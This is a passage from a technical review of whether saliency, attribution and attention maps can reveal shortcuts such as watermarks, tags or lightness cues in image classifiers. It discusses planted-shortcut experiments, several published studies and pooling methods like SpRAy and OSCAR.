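2. Remove regions from both ends of the ranking with the same filler, and report both curves. The first few steps matter most for a small cue, and the area under the whole curve can hide them.

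3. Include baselines that ignore the model: several random orders, an edge detector and distance from the centre. A map borrowed from another picture is also useful, because it has realistic clumps and a realistic position but no information about this picture. A method that does no better than these has not shown that it depends on the model's reasoning for the picture at hand.

4. Test groups as well as single tokens. Suppose the redundant watermark covers two of four patches, so that confidence stays at 0.9 until both are gone and is 0.3 after that. The leave-one-out ranking is then arbitrary, and its average deletion area is 0.65, the same as for random orders. A Shapley map puts the watermark first and gets 0.45. Removing single patches would never reveal the difference.

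5. Compare methods picture by picture and give the uncertainty. If the difference between two methods has a standard deviation of $s$ over $m$ pictures, the standard error of its mean is $s/\sqrt{m}$. With $s=0.2$, 100 pictures give a standard error of 0.02, enough to detect a difference of 0.09 but not one of 0.01. If many pictures come from the same class or photographer, resample whole classes or sources instead of single pictures.

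6. Report the pictures with the suspected cue separately. Suppose a tag adds 0.4 to confidence in 1 per cent of pictures, and one method ranks it 40 tokens too low. In those pictures, this raises the deletion area by up to $0.4\times 40/196=0.08$. Over the whole dataset it adds only 0.0008, so a method could miss every tag and still lead a benchmark.

7. If a method searches for its mask, run it on a blank image. It should not be able to produce an arbitrary class.

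If a map passes all of these tests, we know that the model's output depends on the regions it marks, but not whether any of them is a shortcut. In the four-patch example, swapping the contributions and ranks of the tag and the head leaves every score in the table unchanged, because none of the tests uses the meaning of the label. Low values of $\rho$ do not help identify shortcuts either, because the original prediction may rely on features that detect the tag.

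## Testing the methods on models with a planted shortcut

Ordinary photographs do not come with a list of the cues a model has learned from them. When a map marks a watermark, a tester therefore cannot tell a discovery from a false alarm. Researchers get around this by planting a shortcut themselves, which takes five steps:

1. Choose a cue, such as a hospital tag, and add it to the training pictures of one class.

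2. Train several models on these pictures, each from a different random start.

3. Train control models that have no reason to use the cue, either on pictures without it or on pictures where it is equally common in every class.

4. Add the cue to clean test pictures and count how often the answer changes to the cue's class. This should happen often in the first group of models and rarely in the controls.

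5. Make maps of both groups for the same pictures and check whether the maps tell the groups apart.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, followed this design on three tasks: judging a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, grading arthritis in knee X-rays, and naming ten breeds of dog. They measured reliance with a spurious score. If $f(x)$ is the model's answer for picture $x$, $x^{+}$ is the same picture with the cue added, and $c$ is the class that carried the cue in training, the score is

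$$S=P\big(f(x^{+})=c\ \big|\ f(x)\neq c\big).$$

Suppose the tag appeared only on training X-rays from the class "pre-puberty". If adding it to 100 X-rays that the model puts in other classes changes 90 of its predictions to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a model spurious if it scored above 0.85, and normal if it scored below 0.1 for every cue and class. These thresholds make it clear which models use the cue, but they exclude every model that relies on a cue only in part, as the horse classifier probably did, since most of its horse pictures had no tag.

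### Tags, stripes and blurred backgrounds

Adebayo and colleagues used a text tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, or a blurred background as the planted shortcut. They tested four saliency methods, all of which use gradients and don't remove regions: the input gradient, SmoothGrad (the average gradient over 50 noisy copies of the picture), Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation.

They compared maps using SSIM, the similarity measure from the randomisation checks, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. Three of their comparisons matter most here. The known-cue measure compares a spurious model's map of a tagged picture with an ideal map that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. The false-alarm measure compares a normal model's map of the tagged picture with the same ideal map, so a high value is bad. The unknown-cue measure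 compares the maps that spurious and normal models give for pictures without the tag. A high value means that someone who inspects only untagged pictures will see nothing wrong.

| Tag cue | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, known cue | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, false alarm | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands, unknown cue | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
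| Knees, known cue | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Knees, false alarm | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Knees, unknown cue | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Dogs, known cue | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, false alarm | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs, unknown cue | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

The known-cue values are less encouraging when compared with the false-alarm values. On the dog pictures, the gradient maps of normal models resembled the ideal map more closely than those of models that relied on the tag. For SmoothGrad on the knee images, the known-cue and false-alarm values differed by 0.01. Guided backpropagation had the highest known-cue value on every task, but it also had the highest false-alarm value. The stripe gave similar results. With the blurred background, the known-cue values dropped to between 0.13 and 0.35, so the maps largely missed a cue that decided the models'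 answers.

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible cue that the user already suspects, but cannot reveal an unknown one. The first claim is generous, because a map that marks the tag in both spurious and normal models confirms very little. The second claim rests on the unknown-cue measure, which is hard to interpret. Three of the methods have low values on it, which means that their maps for spurious and normal models differed on ordinary pictures. That difference could be a warning sign, or it could be the difference found between any two separately trained networks. Comparing normal models with one another would distinguish these explanations.

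They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only one of the two groups knew about possible spurious cues. Some participants saw SmoothGrad maps, some saw the training pictures that most influenced the model's answer, and some saw TCAV scores, which measure how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example pictures. A control group saw only the model's predictions.

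| Median rating of the spurious model | Not told about cues | Told about cues |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

Only the people who knew about the cues and saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. People who saw heatmaps gave it a median rating of 3 and the normal model a 4, whether or not they knew about the cues, so the heatmaps had some effect. But a 3 on this scale indicates only doubt, and a developer in a hurry might well release the model anyway.

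### A classifier that reads the maps

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the maps contain more information than these measures indicate. They ran the same tests on an artificial explainer whose heatmaps were pure noise. It scored 0.965 on the known-cue measure, where a perfect explainer scored 1. Its unknown-cue and false-alarm scores, both 0.996, were almost the same as the perfect explainer's 0.991 and 0.990. SSIM can therefore give useless and perfect maps nearly the same scores. This problem must depend on how the maps are scaled, because Adebayo and colleagues found a similarity close to zero between two images of random noise.

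Their alternative is to train a second network to look at a map and decide whether it came from a spurious or a clean model. The Explainer Divergence Score is this network's accuracy on maps from models it has not met before, so 0.5 is guessing. In theory, the network's loss, measured in bits, also has a direct meaning:

$$\text{loss}\approx 1-D,$$

where $D$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the two groups produce the same range of maps and 1 if their maps never overlap. In practice the loss was too unstable to estimate well, so they used accuracy.

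For each cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models to name simple computer-drawn shapes. The map-reading network learned from 70 models of each kind, and the other 30 provided the test. The cues were a small square in the corner, a stripe, and noise over the whole picture. With Integrated Gradients, the only heatmap method they tried, the scores were:

| Pictures | Square | Stripe | Noise |
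|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, all | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| dSprites, other classes, cue absent | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| 3dshapes, all | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 3dshapes, other classes, cue absent | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

The second and fourth rows are surprising. Their images came from classes that never carried the cue, and the images did not contain it, yet the spurious models could still be identified from the maps. Cardozo and colleagues say that a person looking at such maps on 3dshapes would see no obvious sign that a model was spurious.

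This is good evidence that the maps contain information, but it is less useful to someone searching for an unknown shortcut. The map-reading network was given 70 labelled examples of models with the cue it had to detect, while an auditor with one suspicious model has none. It is also unclear whether the network detected reliance on the cue or only exposure to it during training, because the clean models were trained on images without the cue. Controls trained on images where the cue appeared equally often in every class would separate the two explanations.

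### Forcing the model to use the cue

Adding a cue to one class does not guarantee that a model will need it. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) re-examined an earlier test in which each animal had its own type of background and the correct map was supposed to mark only the background. They found that a model trained on those pictures could classify them accurately from the animal alone, from the background alone, or from both. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which compares pairs of models with supposedly known differences in what they use. A model that classifies scenes may ignore an object that goes with the label if the background is enough, so a low score for the object can be correct.

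Their solution is to scramble the labels first. In a task with two classes, they keep each label with probability $r$ and flip it otherwise, then add the cue according to the new label. Without the cue, no classifier can expect an accuracy above

$$p^{*}=\max(r,\,1-r).$$

With $r=0.5$, the original content does not help predict the label. A model that then classifies 190 of 200 test pictures correctly must be using the cue, since guessing would get at least that many right only about once in $10^{44}$ attempts.

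Zhou and colleagues applied this to photographs of easily confused bird species, using ResNet-34, a convolutional network. The cues were a watermark, blur, a change in brightness, a shift in hue, and pixel noise, each confined to part of the picture. They trained 100 models and kept the 70 that exceeded 95 per cent accuracy. For each model, they measured what share of a map's total score, ignoring signs, fell in the region where the cue could appear. A correct map should have nearly all of its score there.

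None of the five methods tested consistently highlighted the planted cue. The methods were the gradient, SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. SHAP did best, placing an average of 69 per cent of its attribution in regions that covered 40 per cent of the picture. A random map would have placed 40 per cent there, so SHAP's result was about halfway between chance and a perfect score. As a model's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the cue had to rise too, but only SHAP's scores for watermarks clearly rose with it. SHAP also did better with larger watermark text, which people are least likely to overlook.

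The measure heavily penalises maps with a little noise everywhere. Suppose the cue covers 5 per cent of the picture and its pixels average a score of 1, while the other pixels average 0.05. The cue's pixels score twenty times higher than the rest, but the cue receives only 51 per cent of the total. The low percentages therefore do not mean that a person looking at the maps would have missed the cue.

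The study also tested values of $r$ above 0.5, where the bird helps to predict the label and a model can use both the bird and the cue. For a perfectly accurate model, the cue's share of the Shapley value is then at least $1.5-r$. If 80 per cent of the labels are still correct ($r=0.8$), for example, the cue should get at least 70 per cent of the score. For watermarks, SHAP's scores fell as $r$ rose, as they should, but the gradient's fell only in pictures where the watermark was present. For the other cues, even SHAP's scores showed no such pattern.

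This study is the most useful of these for judging removal because it includes LIME. SHAP's lead is harder to attribute to removal, since some versions of SHAP hide regions but others, such as Gradient SHAP, use gradients. Adebayo and colleagues found a further problem for LIME when they tested several programs that divide pictures into segments. The programs isolated the tag in its own segment in only 25 per cent of the pictures, and did badly with the stripe and the blur. If a tag shares a segment with part of the object, hiding that segment cannot show which of the two mattered.

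### Watermarks that carry no information

The best control for a planted watermark is a model that was trained on just as many watermarked pictures but didn't learn to use the watermark. For this control, Clark and colleagues trained balanced models on cat and dog pictures with watermarks on half of each. They also trained confounded models with watermarks on 80 per cent of dogs and 20 per cent of cats, and a third group without any watermarks. The fall in the confounded models' AUROC from 0.92 to 0.79 has already shown that they used the watermark.

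The watermark was a pale logo with text, and it covered about 12 per cent of a 128 by 128 pixel picture. Clark and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on five random splits of the data, with five random starts for each. They then made maps of every test picture twice, once with the watermark and once without. The five methods were Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP, deconvolution (a relative of guided backpropagation) and two versions of layer-wise relevance propagation, LRP-ε and LRP-αβ. All of them work backwards through the network. The score was the relative importance of the watermark,

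$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{mean of }|a_i|\text{ over the watermark's pixels}}{\text{mean of }|a_i|\text{ over the whole picture}},$$

where $a_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$. A score of 1 means that the area is no more important than average. For pictures of cats, the mean scores were:

| Training condition and test picture | Deconvolution | Integrated Gradients | Gradient SHAP | LRP-ε | LRP-αβ |
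|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded, watermark | 1.38 | 1.89 | 1.87 | 1.97 | 2.11 |
| Balanced, watermark | 1.36 | 1.72 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.77 |
| No watermarks, watermark | 1.82 | 2.44 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 3.18 |
| Confounded, clean | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.10 | 1.17 | 1.01 |
| Balanced, clean | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.99 |
| No watermarks, clean | 1.24 | 1.17 | 1.16 | 1.19 | 1.13 |

Every method highlighted the watermark in every condition, and the highest scores came from models trained without it, so ranking the models by how brightly the watermark showed up would have led someone to suspect the wrong ones. An edge detector, which does not use the model, scored 1.79 on the watermarked cats. The results were similar when the watermark appeared in a random place in each picture.

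Clark and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in the scores each cause explained. Across all three conditions, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained between 45 per cent (deconvolution) and 67 per cent (LRP-ε), depending on the method. The difference between confounded and balanced training explained only 2 or 3 per cent. They conclude that a feature's importance depends mainly on how much it stands out in the picture, and only slightly on what the model has learned.

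The 3 per cent figure somewhat understates what the maps can do, because it combines watermarked and clean pictures, and the watermark causes most of the variation between them. With Integrated Gradients, the watermark explains 70 per cent of the variation across confounded and balanced models. Training explains 2 per cent, which is about 7 per cent of the remainder.

The means and standard errors also give an estimate of how often one watermarked cat scored with confounded models gets a higher score than another scored with balanced models. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, this happens about 55 per cent of the time with deconvolution, 69 per cent with Integrated Gradients and 75 per cent with LRP-αβ. These scores are averages over five networks, so a single network would probably give less clear results. The maps carry some information about the shortcut, but much too little for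 anyone to find it in one map without a control model for comparison.

This also helps explain why Cardozo and colleagues got much better results. Their map-reading network could use the whole pattern of a map, including places far from the cue, whereas RIW reduces the map to one unsigned number.

### Suppressors and the sign of a score

Even if a watermark is equally common in both classes, a model may have to detect it to correct for it where it covers the animal. A feature that carries no information about the label but helps the model remove interference from another feature is called a suppressor.

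Suppose a model tells dogs from cats by the brightness of a patch of fur, which is 1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A patch of wall beside the animal has a brightness of 0. A watermark adds 2 to both patches. The best rule for balanced data is

$$m=\text{fur}-\text{wall},$$

where a positive margin $m$ means "dog". The wall has no connection with the animal, but without it the model would take a watermarked cat, whose fur now measures 1, for a dog. A model trained on confounded data might subtract less, for example

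$$m=\text{fur}-0.5\times\text{wall},$$

so that a watermark adds 1 to the margin for "dog". In a linear rule like this, blanking a patch to zero lowers the margin by the patch's contribution, so gradient times input and removal give the same scores.

| Watermarked picture | Model | Fur score | Wall score | Total without signs | Total with signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | Balanced | 3 | −2 | 5 | 1 |
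| Cat | Balanced | 1 | −2 | 3 | −1 |
| Dog | Confounded | 3 | −1 | 4 | 2 |
| Cat | Confounded | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Without signs, the watermarked area averages 4 for the balanced model and 3 for the confounded one, so the model without the shortcut looks worse. With signs, the averages are 0 and 1, which equal the watermark's effect on each model. The signs help because the suppressor's two effects cancel when summed over the whole mark and both animals.

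Clark and colleagues discarded the signs before they calculated RIW. Their result therefore applies to unsigned maps, which people often use, but does not establish that signed maps would fail too. In a real network the effects may not cancel as neatly as they do here. The signed test also requires knowing where the watermark is and having pictures of both classes, so it could confirm a suspected shortcut but would not replace a search for unknown ones.

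Suppressors do not seem to explain the experiment's results. If they had been the main cause, the watermark should have received clearly more importance in the balanced models than in models trained without watermarks, but it received less.

### Inverted colours and changes in lightness

The watermark was bright and full of edges. To find out which mattered, Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with inverted colour values, so that 0 stood for white and 1 for black. The images contained the same information, and the models performed almost exactly as before. But with Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, the watermark now lowered the importance of the area it covered. Integrated Gradients did the same for the confounded and balanced models and showed no visible change for the third group. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance.

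Much of this follows from the baseline in Integrated Gradients, because the method multiplies by each pixel's distance from it. The baseline is usually zero, which is far from the white logo in the original images but close to the black logo in the inverted ones. LRP-ε has the same weakness because it behaves much like gradient times input in networks of this kind. Clark and colleagues are right that such maps follow pixel values, but this does not explain the results of methods that never multiply by the input. Region removal has a related problem if the filler matches the cue, since painting a white logo white barely changes the image.

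A second experiment used lightness as the shortcut, a cue with no location in the image. Clark and colleagues took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles and adjusted them to the same spread of lightness. For the confounded condition, they darkened half of the animals and lightened half of the vehicles. For the balanced condition, they darkened a quarter of each class and lightened another quarter. The confounded models scored an AUROC of 0.97 on pictures like their training data and 0.64 on balanced ones, a much larger drop than with the watermark.

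They stored each picture as hue, lightness and saturation, and measured the share of importance that each method assigned to lightness. With four of the methods, the share rose for brighter pictures and fell for darker ones, whatever the training condition. Only the fifth, deconvolution, behaved as a faithful method should. It gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and brightened pictures when the model was confounded, and showed no noticeable difference otherwise. With the watermark, however, deconvolution had been the worst of the five at separating confounded from balanced models, so its success with one cue is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

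### The missing comparison on vision transformers

All of the photographic tests so far used convolutional networks. For vision transformers, the nearest evidence comes from backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a shortcut. A backdoored model behaves normally until a certain patch, the trigger, appears in the picture. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) used an attack that keeps the trigger hidden during fine-tuning. Its maps for transformers, made by attention rollout weighted with gradients, sharply highlighted the trigger. For convolutional networks it used Grad-CAM and Full-Gradient, and the most strongly marked region missed the trigger even when the attack had worked.

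This is encouraging for attention maps that include the class, but the comparison changes both the network and the mapping method, so either could explain the result. The comparison also doesn't rule out false alarms, because a trigger is an out-of-place patch that a transformer without the backdoor might attend to as well.

Transformers are easy subjects for such a test because they readily learn planted shortcuts. In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail, Goel and Sethi (2026) put a small white square in a different place for each class and compared accuracy on test pictures with and without the squares. Vision transformers with position codes lost the most accuracy without the squares, and convolutional networks lost the least. (The abstract instead singles out transformers without position codes, which contradicts the results and the conclusion.) Higher learning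 rates increased the reliance on the squares. A fair test of maps should therefore hold the architecture and training settings fixed, since both affect how much a model relies on the shortcut.

Backdoors also avoid the filler problem, because the tester has both the picture with the trigger and the clean original. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) takes the pixels that a map ranks highest and replaces them with the pixels at the same positions in the original. If the map has found the trigger, this restores a natural photograph, with no grey patch or smear. Anyone who plants a shortcut can do the same, because they also have the original pictures.

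None of these studies compares region removal, saliency maps and attention maps on the same models with a planted shortcut. Zhou and colleagues tested LIME, but only on a convolutional network, and none of the studies tested token dropping. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) benchmarks 13 attribution methods on eight networks, including several kinds of transformer. It measures faithfulness, location, robustness, complexity and compute use, but not whether a map distinguishes models with a shortcut from models without one.

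One could run the missing experiment without much difficulty by training vision transformers under Clark and colleagues' three conditions and making all three kinds of map for the same pictures, keeping the signs. The number of models matters more than the number of pictures, because even a thousand maps of one network describe only that network. With five confounded and five balanced models, the probability that a method would rank every confounded model above every balanced one by chance is 1 in 252, since there are 252 ways to choose which five score highest. With three of each, the probability is 1 in 20.

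### What removal should show in the three conditions

Until someone runs that experiment, the AUROC figures give some idea of how removal would affect the models, since they show how the same models respond when the watermark moves from some pictures to others.

Editing the watermark out should lower a confounded model's log-odds of "dog" in pictures of both animals. For an ideal model, a watermark adds $\log 4\approx 1.39$ to the log-odds of "dog", because watermarks are four times as common on dogs as on cats. Its absence subtracts 1.39, because clean pictures are four times as common among cats. Editing the watermark out should therefore lower the ideal model's log-odds by 2.77.

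Removing the whole watermark should change a balanced model's output by close to zero on average. Clark and colleagues' balanced models scored an AUROC of 0.89 whether the test pictures had watermarks on half of each class, on mostly dogs or on none. Removing only part of the watermark is riskier, because it can make a balanced model look as if it uses a shortcut. In the example with fur and wall, blanking the wall changes the balanced model's answer for a watermarked cat from "cat" to "dog". The model does depend on that patch, but it would be a mistake to report the drop as a shortcut. Leave-one-out risks this mistake when the watermark is large, because it is likely to remove the watermark in pieces.

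Models trained without watermarks are the hardest case. Their AUROC was 0.90 on clean pictures, 0.87 with watermarks on half of each class and 0.85 with watermarks mostly on dogs. Since AUROC was lower when the watermarks were mostly on dogs than when they were split evenly, the unfamiliar mark probably pushed answers slightly towards "cat". The three AUROCs fell in the same order with randomly placed watermarks and with inverted colours. If so, removing the watermark would have a consistent effect even though these models had learned no shortcut. This would correctly show that the output depends on the watermark, but only the training data could show that the models had never learned to associate it with a class.

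| Training | Editing the whole watermark out | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Confounded | "Dog" falls for both animals | Missing the shortcut in clean pictures |
| Balanced | No change on average | Reporting a piece of a suppressor as a shortcut |
| No watermarks | Perhaps a small rise in "dog" | Reporting an unfamiliar object as a learned shortcut |

### Cues that are absent

The first mistake in the table can arise in the confounded condition because an empty corner is as strong a sign of a cat as the watermark is of a dog, yet the corner contains nothing to remove. The result of removal therefore depends on how the model treats the gap. If it responds to a blank patch as it would to a corner without a watermark, blanking a watermark lowers the log-odds of "dog" by 2.77 and blanking an empty corner changes nothing. The map then overstates the effect of the watermark's presence and misses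 the effect of its absence. If the model treats the gap as no evidence either way, as token dropping is meant to achieve, the scores are 1.39 for the watermark and −1.39 for the empty corner, and the maps for both pictures show the cue.

Zhou and colleagues saw the first pattern in practice, with saliency maps often detecting the presence of a watermark better than its absence. They suggest that the network predicts one class when it detects the watermark and the other class by default, and that methods such as LIME can hide a watermark more easily than they can create one. They also warn against counting a highlighted area as an error because it is empty. If one class has a watermark at the top of the picture and the other at the bottom, a model can learn to use only the top. A map that highlights the empty top edge of a picture from the second class is then correct, so a test has to accept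 every place where any version of the cue could appear.

The practical solution is to add the cue as well as remove it. Pasting the watermark into clean cat pictures directly tests whether the classifier relies on the watermark's absence, and the spurious score uses the same edit. This works only if someone already suspects the watermark. If the watermark can appear anywhere, no single region of a clean picture can show that it is absent.

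### Cues that are spread over the picture

Region removal fails to detect lightness and blur shortcuts for a different reason. These cues are redundant, like the repeated watermark. Every part of a darkened photograph is dark, for example, so removing one token leaves the cue in the other 195. If a model responds to average lightness, each token's score will be close to zero, and even dropping half of the tokens leaves the cue in place.

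Fillers can also introduce the shortcut cue. In the experiment with animals and vehicles, the adjusted pictures had an average lightness of about 0.50 and the darkened ones about 0.33. Covering half of an ordinary picture in black lowers its average to about 0.25, which is darker than the typical darkened animal. A confounded model might then classify the picture as an animal because of the filler, regardless of where the black patches are.

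A background blur has a boundary, so one can remove the whole background, but if the classifier's answer then changes, the cause could be the blur, the grass or the sky. The edit has to change only the suspected property, for example by sharpening the background, or by darkening a whole picture and then restoring its brightness. Neither edit produces a map of where the cue lies, but such a map would be of little use for a property that every region shares.

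## Confirming a suspected shortcut across a dataset

Sorting thousands of influence maps by a spuriosity index will bring alarming ones to the top. If the highest score lands on a watermark by accident in one picture out of 500, a collection of 50,000 contains 100 such pictures. A claim about the model therefore needs evidence from pictures chosen without regard to their maps. Pooling the maps of a whole dataset can help narrow a vague worry to a specific suspected shortcut, which researchers can then test by editing pictures and measuring accuracy on separate groups.

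### Clustering the maps

Spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, sorts a classifier's maps into groups that look alike. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* introduced it in four steps:

1. Make a map of every picture in a class with layer-wise relevance propagation.

2. Shrink the maps to one small size, which speeds up the analysis and leaves fewer numbers to compare.

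3. Measure how similar each pair of maps is, and cluster them.

4. Choose the number of clusters from the eigengap, and look at examples from each.

In the basic form of spectral clustering, $W_{ij}$ is the similarity of maps $i$ and $j$, $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the row sums of $W$, and the method computes the eigenvalues of

$$L=D-W.$$

If the maps fall into four groups with no similarity between groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. Real groups overlap a little, so the first four eigenvalues are close to zero, but a jump after the fourth (the eigengap) still suggests four clusters.

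SpRAy found that the Fisher vector classifier used four strategies on horse pictures: detecting a horse and rider, a copyright tag in portrait-format pictures, a tag in landscape-format pictures, and hurdles or other riding equipment. It also exposed a shortcut in the neural network, which had looked sound until then. The network accepts only square pictures, so a program had padded the borders, and the network had learned to use this padding, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. The researchers had missed this when they inspected the maps of all 20 classes by eye. Changing the padding strongly changed the network's output, which is much better evidence of the shortcut than the cluster SpRAy found.

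SpRAy compares maps position by position, so it is best at finding cues that stay in one place. Hinns and Martens point out that a watermark in varying positions would probably end up in several clusters. Something similar happened in the horse result, where one tag was split between two clusters.

### Averaging over named segments

Hinns and Martens avoid the problem by pooling maps by what a region shows. Their Segment Attribution Tables need a saliency map and a second program that outlines named parts of the picture, such as "mane" or "watermark". If segment $i$ has $Z_i$ pixels and $A_p$ is the map's value at pixel $p$, the segment's score is

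$$|\bar a_i|=\left|\frac{1}{Z_i}\sum_{p\in i}A_p\right|.$$

Researchers rank the segments within each picture and then average the scores or ranks across pictures. Relative pooling averages over only the pictures that contain the segment, while absolute pooling counts a missing segment as zero. Suppose a watermark appears in a fifth of the pictures and scores 0.0135 in those, while the mane appears in every picture and scores 0.0051. Relative pooling ranks the watermark first, but absolute pooling lowers its score to 0.0027 and ranks the mane first. Relative pooling is therefore better for finding rare cues, as long as the table also lists how many pictures contain each one.

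To test the tables, Hinns and Martens pasted watermarks into random corners of zebra pictures and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They varied the share of zebras with a watermark and made all the maps on the same fully watermarked test set. The watermark stood out in the tables once about 15 per cent of the training zebras carried it. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until the share reached 25 per cent. At that share, accuracy on clean and watermarked test pictures differed by only 3.6 percentage points, but the watermark already had an average rank of about 2.3 among 12 segments. At the other extreme, a network labelled a picture "zebra" whenever it detected a watermark, so it scored 100 per cent on watermarked pictures and 50 per cent on clean ones.

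Hinns and Martens tested all the networks on the same images, which matters because saliency maps often mark a watermark just for being conspicuous. The watermark was equally conspicuous in every test, so the rise in rank reflects the training. But they trained one network for each training set, and they told the segmentation program to look for a watermark. The experiment shows that the tables can measure a cue someone already suspects, but it doesn't show that they would have revealed the cue otherwise.

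They also tested photographs of actions that mostly take place in one setting, such as climbing on rock walls. For three actions, they compared a network trained on these pictures with one also trained on pictures of climbers, divers and anglers in other settings. The person was the top segment in only one of the six resulting tables, although the second network gave people more weight for all three actions. Rocks and water still ranked high for the second network, whose training data contained many of the usual settings.

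The absolute value in the formula can hide a shortcut. In the earlier example with fur and wall, the balanced and confounded models would look the same because each would average 1 over the dog and the cat. Keeping the sign until after averaging over both classes distinguishes the two models.

### Comparing a model with one that predicts the attribute

Named segments are no help when nobody can see the cue. Networks can often tell a patient's sex from a brain scan, for example, although clinicians generally can't say how. Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues developed OSCAR for such cases in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations*. It tests whether a classifier uses evidence related to a sensitive attribute, such as sex:

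1. Take the test model and train two others. The balanced model learns the same task from data in which the attribute and the label are unrelated. The attribute model learns to predict the attribute from those same pictures.

2. Make a saliency map of every test picture with each model, divide the maps into the same regions, and rank the regions in each map.

3. Take each region's median rank across the pictures. This gives one rank profile per model.

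4. Measure how closely the test model's profile resembles the attribute model's, beyond what both have in common with the balanced model.

Step 4 uses a partial correlation. If $r_{TA}$, $r_{TB}$ and $r_{AB}$ are the ordinary correlations between the profiles of the test model $T$, the attribute model $A$ and the balanced model $B$, it is

$$\rho=\frac{r_{TA}-r_{TB}\,r_{AB}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TB}^2)(1-r_{AB}^2)}}.$$

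Suppose $r_{TA}$ is 0.8. If the balanced model correlates at 0.5 with each of the others, $\rho$ is 0.73, so most of the similarity remains. If it correlates at 0.9 with each, $\rho$ is −0.05. In that case, all three models rely on much the same regions, such as the middle of the picture, and the similarity is not evidence of a shortcut.

The group tested OSCAR on celebrity photographs (CelebA), chest X-rays (CheXpert) and brain scans (ADNI). For the first two, they trained the test models on 9,950 pictures in which the attribute matched the label and 50 in which it didn't.

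| Dataset | Label and attribute | $\rho$, ResNet-50 | $\rho$, InceptionV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Blond hair, gender | 0.96–0.97 | 0.85–0.86 |
| CheXpert | Fluid around the lungs, sex | 0.90–0.92 | 0.76–0.80 |
| ADNI | Alzheimer's disease, sex | 0.89 | not tested |

These high values are unsurprising because 99.5 per cent of the labels matched the attribute, so the test model and the attribute model had almost the same task. Achara and colleagues got a more informative result when they raised the share of exceptions to between 10 and 40 per cent. The partial correlation fell towards zero on CheXpert and became negative on CelebA, while accuracy rose in the group where it was lowest. OSCAR therefore responds to the strength of a shortcut as well as its presence.

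It also distinguished between a model relying on an attribute and merely encoding it. A linear model predicted patients' sex from the internal features of the skewed CheXpert ResNet-50 with an AUROC of 0.92, and from those of the balanced model with an AUROC of 0.91. Finding an attribute in a network's features is therefore poor evidence that the network's predictions depend on it.

To test significance, Achara and colleagues shuffled the regions 10,000 times and counted how often chance gave a partial correlation at least as far from zero as the observed one. They also resampled the test pictures 10,000 times to calculate confidence intervals. The shuffling treats regions as independent, but neighbouring regions largely repeat each other, because Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 produces a map of only 49 cells, which is then enlarged and divided into 196 regions of 16 by 16 pixels. This makes the p-values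 too small. The confidence intervals don't have this problem, and the results were stable when the group retrained the models from different random starts.

OSCAR also maps each region's contribution to $\rho$. This contribution is the product of two standardised residuals, one from the test model and one from the attribute model. It is positive when both models rank a region higher than the balanced model would predict, or when both rank it lower. A bright region may therefore be one that both models rank lower, so the analyst should check the signs of the residuals before calling it a shortcut. The method also needs roughly aligned pictures, such as cropped faces, so it would not suit a watermark that moves between corners.

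### Checking a verdict with noise

A pooled score is more convincing if a different test reaches the same verdict. The noise spuriosity index of Kang and colleagues divides the confidence lost to noise outside the core region by the loss from noise on it, with core masks from Salient ImageNet. It gave the same verdict as their Token Spuriosity Index on 59.5 to 79.5 per cent of pictures, but chance accounts for some of that agreement. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance two tests achieve. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance,

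$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

If two unrelated tests each flag 30 per cent of pictures, the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is $0.3^2+0.7^2=0.58$. At that flagging rate, 59.5 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.04, barely better than chance, and 79.5 per cent gives 0.51.

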